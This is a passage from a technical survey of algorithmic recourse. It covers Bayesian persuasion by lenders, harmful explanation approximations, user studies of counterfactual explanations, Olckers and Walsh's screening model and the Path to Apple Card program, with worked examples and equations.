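Vo, Chau and colleagues ran the closest later test of strategic against fixed recommendations. They trained a predictive model and its recommendations together, then compared the result with models whose recommendations always minimised the predicted score (in their insurance example, lower is better for the customer) plus a penalty for distance. They retrained every model on people's simulated responses, so the comparison shows what better recommendations add.

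| | Joint training | Fixed recommendations (three versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, synthetic insurance data | 0.0002 | 0.007 to 0.01 |
| F1 score, German credit data | 0.90 | 0.84 to 0.86 |

The F1 score combines the share of the model's positive predictions that are right with the share of truly positive cases it finds. Joint training scored highest on both datasets, but it was again the method designed to optimise what was measured, here accurate prediction rather than profit. Vo, Chau and colleagues suggest that joint training produces recommendations that steer people towards profiles where the model predicts well. That helps the lender but doesn't necessarily improve an applicant's finances.

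A decision maker can also plan for people's responses to help applicants. In *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, Jabbari (2026) considers applicants competing for a limited number of places. His method balances their average cost against their chance of being accepted after others have responded. It achieved a higher chance of acceptance than minimum-cost recourse that aimed only for the original cutoff. The objective doesn't include the decision maker's profit, so the advantage comes only from anticipating responses. However, Jabbari assumes that everyone follows the recommendation they receive.

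Very few comparisons report results for both the decision maker and the person affected. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* reports both for mortgages. Rejected women needed more effort than rejected men to reach approval, even under models that passed standard fairness tests. One version of the paper's method cut this gap by more than half while leaving the lender's loss measures broadly stable. Another, which also accounted for how changing one feature affects others, cut the gap by over 90% but increased losses. The lender's risk-adjusted return on capital fell in both cases but stayed positive. These results suggest that a lender can afford to distribute the effort of recourse more evenly, though a gap can also narrow because one group's effort rises.

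Measuring real outcomes would give a more neutral test. In *Algorithmic Recourse for Long-Term Improvement*, Kanamori, Kobayashi and colleagues look for actions that make a good outcome, such as repayment, more likely as well as change the model's prediction. They point out that existing methods can't ensure such improvement without knowing how features affect outcomes. The 2020 game assumes this knowledge, whereas their system learns as it assigns actions to a sequence of people.

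Standard benchmarks don't yet measure whether the person goes on to repay a loan or what the lender earns. *RecourseBench* (2026), for example, scores methods on whether a change reverses the decision, how large it is, how many features it alters and how closely the new profile resembles real data. Game-based explanations will usually do worse on size, and any better outcome they produce doesn't count toward their score.

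A bank could also include both sides in its objective by adding λ times each applicant's surplus to its own margin, with λ setting how much the surplus counts:

$$\max_{A \subseteq \mathcal{P}_\pi,\; |A| \le k} \; \sum_{x_i \text{ rejected}} P(x_i) \max_{x \in A \cap R(x_i)} \Big[ P(y=1 \mid x) - \gamma + \lambda\big(1 - c(x_i, x)\big) \Big]$$

If the policy accepts or rejects each profile with certainty, the greedy algorithm keeps its 63% guarantee. Each group still contributes the value of its best available target, so this objective is also monotone and submodular. In the three-group example with one explanation, a λ of 0.2 is enough for the bank to choose p3 instead of p2.

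## What the individual knows and how explanations change it

In the game so far, the bank guarantees to accept the profile it recommends, so an applicant who receives an explanation knows what following it will bring. Real advice often comes without such a guarantee. A lender might suggest paying off some debt, and the applicant then has to judge whether the suggestion is worth following. How much they gain depends on what they already believe about the bank's rule and on the form the advice takes.

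### Advice as persuasion

*Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2021) treats this kind of advice as Bayesian persuasion, a game in which one party has information that the other lacks and commits in advance to a way of revealing it. Here the bank will know its assessment rule, but the applicant won't. Before the bank trains the rule on data, both have the same beliefs about what the rule will be. This shared prior might, for example, give a high probability to rules that depend heavily on payment history.

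The bank moves first by publishing a signalling policy, which specifies the probability of recommending each action under each possible rule. It then trains the rule, looks at the applicant's features and recommends an action. Because the applicant knows the signalling policy, they use the recommendation to update their beliefs about the rule. They then choose the action with the highest expected payoff, and the bank applies the rule to their new features.

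Harris and colleagues give the example of a bank in which one department sets the credit threshold and another advises applicants, so the bank can't adjust the rule to suit its advice.

Applicants know that the bank has its own interests, so they will follow a recommendation only if they expect to gain by it. A signalling policy is Bayesian incentive-compatible if nobody who receives a recommendation could expect to do better by taking a different action:

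$$\mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta) \mid a \text{ recommended}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[u(a',\theta) \mid a \text{ recommended}] \quad \text{for every action } a'$$

Here θ is the rule and u(a, θ) is the applicant's payoff from action a under that rule. The condition has to hold for every action a that the bank ever recommends, and the alternatives a′ include doing nothing.

### How much useless advice a bank can give

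Harris and colleagues illustrate this with an applicant who can either do nothing or pay off some debt, which raises their credit score. The bank accepts anyone whose score reaches a cutoff, but the applicant doesn't know the cutoff. The bank gains 1 if the applicant pays off the debt, whether or not it grants the loan. The applicant gets 1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, so being accepted rather than rejected is worth 2, twice as much as in the earlier examples. Paying off the debt costs the applicant c.

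Depending on the cutoff, paying off the debt may be useless (the applicant fails even with the higher score), decisive, or unnecessary (the applicant already qualifies). Let P(M) be the prior probability that it is decisive. The bank always recommends paying off the debt when that would be decisive. Otherwise, the bank recommends paying it off with probability q and doing nothing with probability 1 − q.

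An applicant who hears the recommendation to pay should therefore believe that paying is decisive with probability

$$\frac{P(M)}{P(M) + q\,(1 - P(M))}$$

Paying is worthwhile if twice this probability is at least c. Solving for q gives

$$q \le \frac{P(M)\,(2 - c)}{c\,(1 - P(M))}$$

The bank chooses the largest q that meets this condition, up to 1. An applicant who is told to do nothing knows that paying would make no difference, so they follow that advice too.

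Suppose P(M) is 0.3 and c is 1. The bank can then set q to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, so that it recommends paying with total probability 0.3 + 0.43 × 0.7 = 0.6. Paying is decisive in half of those cases, so following the recommendation brings an expected benefit of 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the cost.

If the bank says nothing, the applicant expects a benefit of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 from paying off the debt, which is less than the cost of 1, and so keeps the debt. If the bank discloses the cutoff, the applicant pays off the debt only when doing so changes the decision, and then gains 2 − 1 = 1. In the next table, the applicant's surplus is the average gain compared with doing nothing.

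| What the bank does | Bank's payoff | Applicant's surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Recommends an action | 0.6 | 0 |
| Discloses the cutoff | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Harris and colleagues conclude that the best incentive-compatible recommendations never leave either side worse off in expectation. For the applicant, this is true compared with silence, because following each recommendation is at least as good as taking the action they would have chosen without advice. Compared with full disclosure, recommendations can leave the applicant worse off and never better off, because an applicant who knows the rule can always pick the best action. In this example, the applicant loses the whole 0.3.

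In this example, the applicant gains nothing from the advice whenever q is below 1, since the bank raises q until the applicant is indifferent. This result may understate what the applicant gets from paying off debt, because the applicant's payoff in the model includes only the decision and the cost, even though Harris and colleagues treat creditworthiness as something both sides want.

They also proved that the bank's advantage over both alternatives can be almost as large as its maximum payoff. If c is 0.2 and P(M) is 0.09, the bank gets 0.9 by recommending, 0.09 by disclosing the cutoff and 0 by saying nothing. Applicants follow the advice because the burden is small, although nine times out of ten it makes no difference to the decision.

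In the example, the advice comes before the decision. An applicant whom the bank has already rejected can rule out that the change is unnecessary. Suppose the remaining 0.7 consists of a 0.4 chance that paying is useless and a 0.3 chance that it is unnecessary. After a rejection, the probability that paying is decisive rises to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and the bank can recommend paying in 75% of the cases where it is useless. Half of the people who follow the advice are then rejected again after paying off the debt.

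A bank that gives counterfactual explanations can't do this, because it has to accept anyone who reaches the profile it named. European law may also prevent it, because just recommending that someone pay off debt doesn't give the kind of counterfactual information the Court of Justice suggested.

The bank's payoff of 0.6 again depends on commitment. Once the bank knows the cutoff, it would rather always recommend paying. If applicants expected that, they would learn nothing about the cutoff from the recommendation and would keep their debts. Harris and colleagues argue that the bank commits itself by announcing the signalling policy before it trains the rule. But as with a published lottery, no single applicant can tell whether the bank keeps to its policy, so someone would have to audit its advice across many applicants.

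### Finding the best signalling policy

Harris and colleagues extend the model to linear rules with any finite number of features and actions. There are infinitely many such rules, but applicants care only about the differences in payoff between actions, so rules that give the same differences can share one region R. In the credit score example, the useless and unnecessary cases form a single region because in both, paying off the debt only loses the applicant c.

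The bank then has to choose p(a|R), the probability of recommending action a when the rule lies in region R. If p(R) is the prior probability of the region and v(a) is the bank's payoff from action a, the best policy solves

$$\begin{aligned} \max \quad & \sum_{R} \sum_{a} p(R)\, p(a|R)\, v(a) \\ \text{subject to} \quad & \sum_{R} p(R)\, p(a|R)\, \big[u(a,R) - u(a',R)\big] \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } a, a' \\ & \sum_a p(a|R) = 1, \quad p(a|R) \ge 0 \end{aligned}$$

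The first constraint is incentive compatibility, and the second line makes the p(a|R) valid probabilities. This is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. The bank could recommend what applicants would do without advice, or what they would do if they knew the rule. Both policies satisfy the constraints, so the best policy earns the bank at least as much as silence or full disclosure.

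The difficulty is that the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of features. With ten features and four options for each (leaving it alone or making one of three improvements), there can be more than a million regions, even if an applicant can change only one feature.

Harris and colleagues therefore adapted an approximation that draws K rules at random from the prior and solves the linear program for those alone:

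$$K = \left\lceil \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{2(m^2 + 1)}{\delta} \right\rceil$$

Here m is the number of actions, ε is the allowed error and δ is the allowed chance of exceeding it. For five actions, with ε and δ both at 0.05, about 5,600 sampled rules are enough to give the bank at least a 95% chance of a payoff within 0.05 of the best possible. This number doesn't depend on how many features there are.

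The approximation also relaxes incentive compatibility, so applicants might expect to gain up to ε by ignoring the advice. Since the exact policy can already leave applicants no better off than they would be without advice, the approximate policy could leave them slightly worse off.

### The home equity experiment

To see how much a lender might gain, Harris and colleagues simulated responses from customers in a dataset on home equity credit, which is borrowing against the value of a home. The dataset covers 9,282 customers and has 23 features, of which they used four, including the share of payments that weren't overdue and the ratio of a customer's balance to the credit limit. Each simulated customer could improve one of the four or do nothing.

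A simple model trained on these features predicted repayment correctly for 71% of the customers in a test set. Harris and colleagues kept the 1,320 people whose repayment it had predicted correctly. The lender gained 1 from each person who made any of the four changes, so its highest possible score was 1,320. Customers' beliefs about the rule were centred on the true rule, with varying amounts of uncertainty.

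Recommendations earned the lender at least as much as either silence or full disclosure in every setting, and considerably more on average. The advantage grew as customers became less certain about the rule. It disappeared when changes were easy and effective enough for customers to make them anyway.

The ranking was guaranteed because the linear program allows the lender to copy either alternative. The size of the gain is more informative, but it depends on costs the researchers generated from invented comparisons between actions. They also measured only the lender's utility, so the experiment doesn't show how the customers fared.

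### What secrecy can cost the decision maker

A bank that profits from applicants' uncertainty has a reason to keep them uncertain, but secrecy also has drawbacks that the persuasion model leaves out. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, consider a decision maker that judges people one at a time and corrects its rule after mistakes. People can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones, much as students might rely on previous years' admission cutoffs.

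In the worst case, the decision maker makes many more mistakes than it would if it revealed each rule. If people weight each past rule at 90% of the next one, mistakes can rise roughly tenfold. In other cases, they rise in proportion to the largest number of starting profiles from which people can reach the same profile.

The second result comes from what the decision maker can observe. People who know they can't reach any accepted profile don't change their features, so the decision maker sees their true ones. People who are guessing may change theirs anyway, and many original profiles could have led to the one the decision maker sees. This is probably less of a problem for a bank that explains rejections, because it already has each person's original application. The results are also about the number of mistakes on worst-case sequences of people, while Harris and colleagues' bank cares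 about which actions people take. Even so, a bank that hides its rule may find it harder to learn who is creditworthy.

### When a simplified model misleads

A bank or insurer that wants to keep its full model private could publish a simpler approximation instead. Vo, Chau and colleagues show that such approximations can lead people to make changes whose burden outweighs the benefit. They call such a response harmful because, under the real model, the person would have been better off making no change.

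In one example, an insurer predicts a customer's risk as g(x) = x², where x is a single feature and a lower prediction means a lower premium. The customer starts at x = 5, with a predicted risk of 25. The insurer explains the prediction with the tangent line at that point, f(x) = 10x − 25. Lowering x by 3 would cost the customer 27.

According to the line, this change would cut the predicted risk by 30, for a net gain of 3, and no other change looks better. The customer makes it. The real prediction falls only from 25 to 4, a cut of 21, so the customer ends up 6 worse off. (The line predicts a risk of −5 at the new profile, which might have made an alert customer suspicious.)

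The line is accurate close to the starting point but exaggerates the benefit of a large change. To rule out harm for every possible cost function, an approximation f has to satisfy

$$f(x_0) - f(x) \;\le\; g(x_0) - g(x) \quad \text{whenever } g(x) < g(x_0)$$

where x₀ is the person's current profile. In other words, it must never overstate the benefit of a change that would really help. If it does so for some profile, a person's cost could fall between the real benefit and the promised one, as 27 falls between 21 and 30. If that profile also looks like the best choice, the person will move there and lose.

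This condition is necessary but doesn't guarantee safety, because an approximation could also predict a benefit from a change that brings none. If the inequality holds for every profile x, nobody who takes the approximation at face value can come to harm. A tangent to an upward-curving function, like the one in the example, always lies on or below the curve, so it overstates the benefit of any improvement large enough for the curve to bend away from the line.

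Vo, Chau and colleagues point out that common explanation methods don't meet the condition by design. They include LIME, which fits a simple model around one person's profile, and SHAP, which gives each feature a score for its contribution to a prediction. A SHAP score may not even show which way to change a feature. In another of their examples, raising a feature from its current value of 4 would lower a customer's predicted risk. With the same insurer's model and the same customer, the feature's score is −3 if other customers' values are spread evenly between 2 and 5, but +12 if they range evenly from 2 to 8.

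The same necessary condition applies to people who combine an explanation with prior beliefs. For them, f is the average prediction they expect at each profile after hearing the explanation.

### Why a stated result protects people

An insurer can avoid the problem by recommending one profile and stating the prediction the customer would get with it. The customer knows their current prediction, the stated one and their own cost of changing, so they will decline any recommendation that would leave them worse off. Counterfactual explanations are one example of such a recommendation. This approach protects customers only if they would really get the stated prediction and do not try a different change.

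Stating the result also makes this guarantee different from the one in the persuasion model. Harris and colleagues' applicants do no worse on average across all the rules the bank might have trained, but under the actual rule an applicant may pay off debt without changing the decision, which is a harmful response in Vo, Chau and colleagues' sense. If the bank in the credit score example had to state the decision with and without the payment, applicants would pay only when it changed the decision. The bank's payoff would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, and the applicant's surplus would rise from 0 to 0.3. In this simple case, the applicant would do as well as under full disclosure without learning the cutoff.

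A decision maker that wants to avoid harm also loses very little by using this format. If some other explanation would lead a person to make a non-harmful change, the decision maker could recommend that change directly and state its result, and the person would accept. Vo, Chau and colleagues compare this with the revelation principle in economics. Under that principle, a direct procedure that gives people no reason to lie can achieve whatever a complicated one can.

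The argument works for any list of individuals, but an insurer needs a general policy that chooses recommendations from the data it has on file. Vo, Chau and colleagues therefore assume that people with the same observed features respond identically to the same explanation, which they call conditional homogeneity. Suppose three customers look identical on file but have different costs. An approximate model might lead each to make a different change, but a single recommendation can produce at most two responses, because each customer either accepts it or changes nothing.

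They describe the assumption as weaker than the usual one in persuasion models, which requires the decision maker to know exactly how people will respond. Here the decision maker only has to sort people into groups that respond alike. This is still demanding, and the two debtors who each owed 3,250 dollars would violate it because their costs differed. An insurer could reduce such differences by asking customers about their preferences, such as whether they would rather take a defensive driving course or install a driving monitor.

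Under that assumption, the best policy of recommendations with stated results is at least as good for the decision maker as any other explanation method that avoids harm, whatever the decision maker's objective. A decision maker willing to cause some harm may do better, as the bank in the credit score example does when it leaves out the result.

Vo, Chau and colleagues tested the guarantee on 100 simulated people with one feature each. These people responded to the model g(x) = x⁴ − x² + 1, and lower predictions were again better. The researchers compared recommendations with two kinds of approximation.

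| Explanation | People it left worse off |
|---|---|
| LIME | 95% |
| Curve fitted at the person's own profile | 49% |
| Randomly chosen recommendation with its stated result | 0% |

The zero follows from the assumption that people decline bad offers. The other two figures depend heavily on the choice of model. Most of the simulated people started near the middle of the curve, where predictions fall as x moves away from 0, but further out the curve turns upwards. An approximation fitted near the middle can miss that turn and lead people to go too far. The experiment is good evidence that approximations can do harm, but approximations of a smoother model might mislead far fewer people.

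### How well people use feature weights

All these models assume that people work out their best response to whatever they know. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, tested this by asking 100 people to advise a relative on preparing for college applications. Participants received a truthful and complete explanation in the form of a bar chart showing the weight an AI system gave to each part of an application, such as the résumé and cover letter.

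Each participant had 10 hours to divide between the parts. Each of the first four hours spent on a part raised its score by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5, and each hour after that by 1. The researchers varied the number of parts and whether the weights were similar or very different.

| Parts and weights | Best answer | All 10 hours on one part | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, similar weights | 21 | 0 | 6 |
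| Four, similar weights | 14 | 1 | 10 |
| Two, different weights | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Four, different weights | 1 | 1 | 22 |

Two-thirds of participants found a best answer when the weights were similar, but only 6 out of 48 did when the weights differed. With two parts and different weights, the best plan was to spend eight hours on the résumé and two on the cover letter, but participants gave the résumé about two hours too few on average. With four parts, they gave the most important one an average of about four hours too few, and 18 of the 24 participants spent time on a LinkedIn profile that was never worth it.

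Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that people overestimate small weights and underestimate large ones, as they often do with probabilities. The results fit that explanation, but also others. Participants had to combine the weights with returns that fell in steps, so some may have read the chart correctly and got the arithmetic wrong. Others may have disliked leaving any part of the application unimproved, a possibility that Ebrahimi and colleagues also raise. When the weights were similar, some people spent too long on the résumé, apparently because it started with a lower score.

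Whatever the cause, most people did not respond optimally in the harder versions, even with full disclosure. The surplus of 0.3 that the applicant gets from disclosure in the credit score example is therefore an upper limit, reached only if the applicant uses the information perfectly. Most people could probably do that in the example, which has a single cutoff and one possible change, but they might do much worse with a rule that combines dozens of features.

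Such mistakes can hurt the decision maker too. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' model, people who misjudge the weights may do more than they need to, or fall short of the cutoff. A decision maker that doesn't anticipate these errors is worse off if most of the people who fall short are qualified. If it adjusts its rule to allow for the errors, qualified people can end up better off than if everyone had responded perfectly.

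### How people use counterfactual explanations

Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, studied people who received a specific recommendation. Participants played career counsellors for students turned down for an internship. Each student's résumé rated four skills from 0 to 5 stars, and the participant could choose up to four courses, each adding one star. Participants earned a bonus if the student's next application succeeded, and a larger one if the student could finish the courses sooner.

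In the first experiment, participants saw one of two kinds of explanation on each task. A counterfactual explanation showed the nearest résumé that would have succeeded. Reason codes, which lenders already use in credit scoring, listed the three most important skills in order. The researchers also varied the course timetable, which neither the selection model nor the explanations took into account. On a convenient timetable, a student could complete the recommended courses in two semesters. On an inconvenient timetable, those courses took three semesters, although a different set would have worked in two.

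Two further experiments compared reason codes with a bar chart of the skills' weights and with a pair of counterfactual explanations. Each analysis included 100 to 102 people. In the next table, the figures in brackets are the results for reason codes in the same experiment. The numbers of semesters are averages for successful applications only.

| Explanation | Successful applications | Semesters, convenient timetable | Semesters, inconvenient timetable |
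|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% (77.2%) | 2.00 (2.08) | 2.90 (2.47) |
| Bar chart of weights | 81.0% (79.2%) | 2.09 (2.06) | 2.62 (2.52) |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% (72.3%) | 2.00 (2.01) | 2.95 (2.36) |

A single counterfactual explanation didn't produce significantly more successful applications than reason codes. On the inconvenient timetable, it led people to slower plans. Every successful plan took two or three semesters, and the average with the counterfactual explanation was 2.90, so about nine in ten took three. With reason codes, about half took two. Most participants copied the recommended courses closely, and few looked for a faster route.

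A pair of counterfactual explanations raised the success rate well above that for reason codes. It also led to faster plans when one of the two recommendations suited the timetable, averaging 2.13 semesters against 2.34. When neither did, people again followed the advice and took longer. Despite this, 74% of participants preferred one counterfactual to reason codes and 75% preferred two, because they liked having exact targets.

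These results partly support the assumption that people choose only between the recommended profile and their current one. Participants seldom searched for alternatives, even when a better one existed and they could earn a larger bonus. The choice of recommendation therefore matters more, since a bank that names a demanding target can expect few applicants to find an easier one. Even non-harmful advice can delay people, since a student who takes three semesters to get the internship could have had it a semester earlier.

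The study provides less evidence on whether people decline advice that is too demanding. Participants chose courses for imaginary students and earned a bonus only if the application succeeded, so they had no reason to recommend doing nothing. Tominaga and colleagues found that willingness to act did not fall steadily with distance, which suggests that people may not weigh the difficulty of a change as precisely as the game assumes. In the course study, more than a fifth of the applications with a single counterfactual failed, although copying the recommended courses would have guaranteed success. A bank that expects every applicant to respond optimally is therefore likely to overestimate its gain.

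The persuasion model is even more demanding, because an applicant has to know the bank's signalling policy, work out how often its advice is useless, and revise their beliefs accordingly. Many of the people who struggled to divide ten hours using a bar chart would probably find this harder, and some might simply trust the advice.

A bank that expected such trust could recommend paying off debt every time. In the credit score example, it would earn 1 from each trusting applicant instead of 0.6, and those applicants would lose 0.4 on average compared with ignoring the advice. Incentive compatibility would not protect them, because it limits the bank only if applicants recognise advice that isn't worth following. A stated result would protect them better, because even applicants who knew nothing about the bank's signalling policy could see that paying off the debt would not change the decision.

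## When a decision maker offers recourse and when it withholds it

In the games so far, a bank that explained its decisions did so for every applicant it rejected. A lender can also reject people without offering them any route to approval. Olckers and Walsh show that it may do this because too many of the people who completed the steps it recommended would still be bad borrowers. Another reason, given by Chen and colleagues, is that advice to one applicant can help others lie.

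### A bank with three options

In the September 2026 version of Olckers and Walsh's model, each applicant is either profitable or unprofitable. Applicants know which they are, but the bank sees only a score, which it uses to work out the probability p that an applicant is profitable. The bank can accept the applicant, reject them or offer recourse. An offer of recourse comes with a requirement r, such as an amount of debt to pay off, and the bank accepts anyone who meets it.

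The bank gains a_H by accepting a profitable applicant and loses a_L by accepting an unprofitable one. Meeting the requirement adds δr to the bank's payoff in both cases, where δ is the productivity of recourse. Applicants value acceptance at v and complete the requirement if the cost is no more than that. Part of the cost rises with r and is at least as high for unprofitable applicants as for profitable ones. The rest is random, and applicants learn it only after they receive the offer. If q_H(r) and q_L(r) are the chances that profitable and unprofitable applicants complete the requirement, the bank's average payoffs are

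$$\begin{aligned} \text{Accept:} \quad & p\,a_H - (1-p)\,a_L \\ \text{Reject:} \quad & 0 \\ \text{Offer recourse:} \quad & p\,(a_H + \delta r)\,q_H(r) + (1-p)\,(\delta r - a_L)\,q_L(r) \end{aligned}$$

Recourse therefore makes the people who complete it more valuable to the bank. It can also filter applicants, because the profitable ones are at least as likely as the others to finish. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez's game has no such filter, since everyone who reaches a given profile has the same outcome probability.

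### When the bank never rejects anyone outright

Suppose the bank is certain that an applicant is unprofitable (p = 0). The bank loses a_L if it accepts the applicant and earns q_L(r)(δr − a_L) on average if it offers recourse. Offering recourse is at least as good as rejection in only two cases, which Olckers and Walsh call compensation and screening.

Under compensation, some unprofitable applicants would meet the requirement, but doing so makes up for the loss, so δr is at least a_L. Under screening, the requirement is so demanding that no unprofitable applicant would complete it. If either kind of requirement is available, the bank can offer it to applicants with any score and do no worse than by rejecting them, because it never loses money on profitable applicants who finish. If neither is available, the bank will reject at least the applicants it is sure are unprofitable.

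Compensation gives even an unprofitable applicant a real chance of acceptance, while an offer of recourse under screening is effectively a rejection. In both cases, a bank could truthfully report that it offers recourse to everyone.

### Why the offers fall on both sides of the old cutoff

Now suppose that neither condition holds, and that the bank would rather accept outright an applicant who is certain to be profitable than risk losing them by setting a requirement. The bank then rejects applicants at p = 0 and accepts them at p = 1.

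Without recourse, the bank would accept anyone whose p is at least

$$p^A = \frac{a_L}{a_H + a_L}$$

At this cutoff, the expected gain and loss from accepting someone cancel out, so accepting and rejecting both have an expected payoff of 0. Offering recourse must be better because profitable applicants complete it at least as often as unprofitable ones. The expected gains therefore still cover the expected losses, and each person who completes it adds δr.

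Since recourse is strictly better at the cutoff, it is also better for applicants slightly below and slightly above it. As p falls, the bank's payoff from recourse falls too, until it reaches 0 at some lower limit. As p rises, the payoff from accepting outright catches up at an upper limit. It overtakes only once, because the payoff from each requirement is a straight line in p, and the best of these lines at each point form a curve that bends upwards. The bank's best rule therefore has three regions:

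$$\begin{cases} \text{reject} & \text{if } p < \underline{p} \\ \text{offer recourse} & \text{if } \underline{p} \le p < \bar{p} \\ \text{accept} & \text{if } p \ge \bar{p} \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } \underline{p} < p^A < \bar{p}$$

Applicants between the lower limit and p^A gain because they now have a chance of acceptance. Those between p^A and the upper limit lose because the bank would otherwise have accepted them without conditions. The joint choice of policy and explanations hurt profitable applicants in the same way, but there the bank knew everyone's costs and everyone it targeted made the change, whereas here many applicants in this upper range never get the loan.

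### A worked example

In Olckers and Walsh's example, a_H is 1 and a_L is 1.5, so without recourse the bank accepts anyone whose chance of being profitable is at least 0.6. Acceptance is worth 5 to an applicant. Each unit of the requirement adds 0.15 to the bank's payoff, and it costs a profitable applicant 1 and an unprofitable one 1.2. The random part of the cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The bank can set the requirement between 0.5 and 2.8. This range is too low for compensation, which requires 10, or for screening, which requires about 4.2.

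When the bank can offer recourse, it rejects applicants below 0.362, offers recourse to those from 0.362 to 0.661, and accepts the rest outright. The next table applies the model's formulas to three applicants. The figures in brackets are the payoffs when the bank can't offer recourse.

| Chance that the applicant is profitable | Requirement | Chance of completing it | Bank's payoff | Applicant's payoff |
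|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.80 | 19% | 0.068 (0) | 0.19 (0) |
| 0.60 | 2.69 | 21% | 0.117 (0) | 0.22 (5) |
| 0.65 | 2.27 | 26% | 0.146 (0.125) | 0.33 (5) |

The applicant at 0.65 goes from a certain loan to a 26% chance of one, and must bear the cost of meeting the requirement to get it. The bank's payoff rises by only 0.021. If applicants were spread evenly across all values of p, those above 0.6 would together lose about six times as much as those below it would gain.

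The losses are this large partly because of the numbers chosen. For half of all applicants, the random part of the cost alone exceeds the value of the loan, so they would decline even the easiest requirement. If the random part ran only up to 6, the applicant at 0.65 would have a 43% chance of finishing. But the upper limit would rise from 0.661 to 0.74, so the bank would impose a requirement on more people it would otherwise have accepted. The lower limit would stay the same, so no more applicants would gain a route to acceptance.

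The bank sets the highest requirement for the least promising applicants. At the lower limit, the requirement is the maximum of 2.8. The bank would set it even higher if it could, because a tough requirement deters unprofitable applicants more than profitable ones. The requirement falls to 2.18 at the upper limit.

### Why more productive recourse can mean stricter requirements

Olckers and Walsh show that a bank may ask people to pay off more debt, rather than less, when paying it off does more to make them reliable borrowers.

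One part of the bank's payoff from recourse depends on which applicants complete the requirement, and the other is δ times the average improvement per offer. That average is the requirement multiplied by the chance that someone completes it, so it is small when the requirement is very low or so high that few people complete it. In the example, it is largest when the requirement is about 2.3.

When p is 0.60, the bank sets the requirement at 2.69, above that level, to put off unprofitable applicants. When p is 0.65, it sets it at 2.27, slightly below the level of 2.34 that would produce the most improvement at that p, because it is more worried about losing a good customer. A higher δ gives the bank more reason to care about improvement, so it moves both requirements towards the level that produces the most. The requirement therefore falls for the applicant at 0.60 and rises for the one at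 0.65. With these linear costs, it rises for an applicant when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{a_L c_L}{a_H c_H} = 1.8$$

where c_H and c_L are the costs of one unit of the requirement to profitable and unprofitable applicants. In the example, this means a p above about 0.643.

The effect is small in this example. Raising δ by a third, from 0.15 to 0.20, lowers the requirement from 2.69 to 2.59 at 0.60 and raises it from 2.27 to 2.29 at 0.65. The change in who receives an offer matters more. The recourse region grows from 0.362–0.661 to 0.310–0.677, so some applicants who would have been rejected get a chance, and some who would have been accepted outright no longer are. If recourse is productive enough, the bank accepts no one outright, even applicants it knows to be profitable.

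Recourse can be useful to the bank even when δ is 0, meaning that completing it does not improve the applicant. It then works only as a test, and it does so only if profitable applicants find it easier than unprofitable ones do. The bank could therefore profit from asking for paperwork that has no other use, provided its better customers were more willing to complete it.

### Whether the bank would keep to its rule

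In the full-information game, it was never in the bank's interest to carry out its threat to reject profitable applicants who didn't improve. In the screening model it sometimes is, because failing to complete the requirement is evidence that an applicant is less likely to be profitable. After an applicant with a p of 0.60 fails, their chance of being profitable drops to 0.58, which is below the cutoff of 0.6, so the bank prefers to reject them.

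For an applicant at 0.65, the chance drops only to 0.64, and the bank would do better to accept. In the example, the threat is no longer believable above a p of about 0.62, so for most of the people who lose outright acceptance, the bank has to commit to a rejection it will later regret. Olckers and Walsh note that this problem disappears if giving up ends the application for good. The promise to accept people who finish is easier to keep, since on average the bank never loses by accepting them.

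### Path to Apple Card

Apple offers recourse to people who are declined for its credit card. MacRumors' *Apple Launches 'Path to Apple Card' Program to Help Declined Applicants* (2020) describes an optional program, lasting up to four months, that tells applicants why they were declined and what could help them qualify. Olckers and Walsh cite a company announcement that more than 200,000 people had completed the program and obtained the card by January 2024.

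Apple says that a declined applicant may receive an invitation if Goldman Sachs, which issues the card, determines that they could meet its requirements after finishing the steps. These include paying bills on time, clearing overdue balances and reducing credit card and personal loan debt to an individual target. One applicant quoted by Olckers and Walsh had to pay off a card that had gone to a collections agency and cut credit card debt from over $4,000 to under $670 in four months.

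The scheme fits the lower part of the three-region rule, since the bank doesn't invite applicants it thinks would still fall short. There is no comparable evidence about the upper part. The 200,000 approvals may not all be gains from the scheme. Everyone in it had been declined, but the model suggests that a lender with such a scheme may decline some people it would otherwise have approved, and the 200,000 would include them too. Comparing the lender's approval cutoff before and after the launch in June 2020 would show whether this happened, though the lender would have to account for other changes in its business.

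The scheme also commits the bank to less than the model does. People who finish receive an invitation to reapply within 14 days, but a fall in income or a rise in monthly payments can still affect the decision. People who don't finish can reapply at any time, so the bank hasn't committed to turning them away.

### When advice helps other people to lie

Goldman Sachs reviews participants' credit every month, which makes it hard to fake paying off a loan. Chen and colleagues study lenders that can't check as easily, so applicants can misreport their features by copying an accepted profile instead of making a real change.

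The system moves first by training the most accurate classifier it can, without accounting for how people will respond. Rejected people then ask for recourse. The system works out the easiest real change for each of them and decides whom to tell. Next, each person who was accepted at the start or received a recommendation publishes the corresponding accepted profile with a fixed probability, for example on an online forum. Finally, each rejected person sees the public profiles and chooses to make the recommended change, copy a public profile or do nothing.

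A real change from x to x' has cost c_R(x, x'), and misreporting has cost c_M(x, x'). Acceptance is worth 1, so people choose the option with the lower cost, or do nothing if neither cost is below 1. Anyone who wasn't offered recourse can only misreport or do nothing. The decision maker can't tell a real change from a misreport, but only a real change affects whether the person repays.

The system's utility is its true positives minus its false positives. This is like gaining 1 from every loan that borrowers repay and losing 1 on every default, so the break-even level γ is 0.5. On average, a newly accepted applicant contributes

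$$\begin{aligned} \text{after a real change:} \quad & 2P(y=1 \mid x') - 1 \\ \text{after misreporting:} \quad & 2P(y=1 \mid x) - 1 \end{aligned}$$

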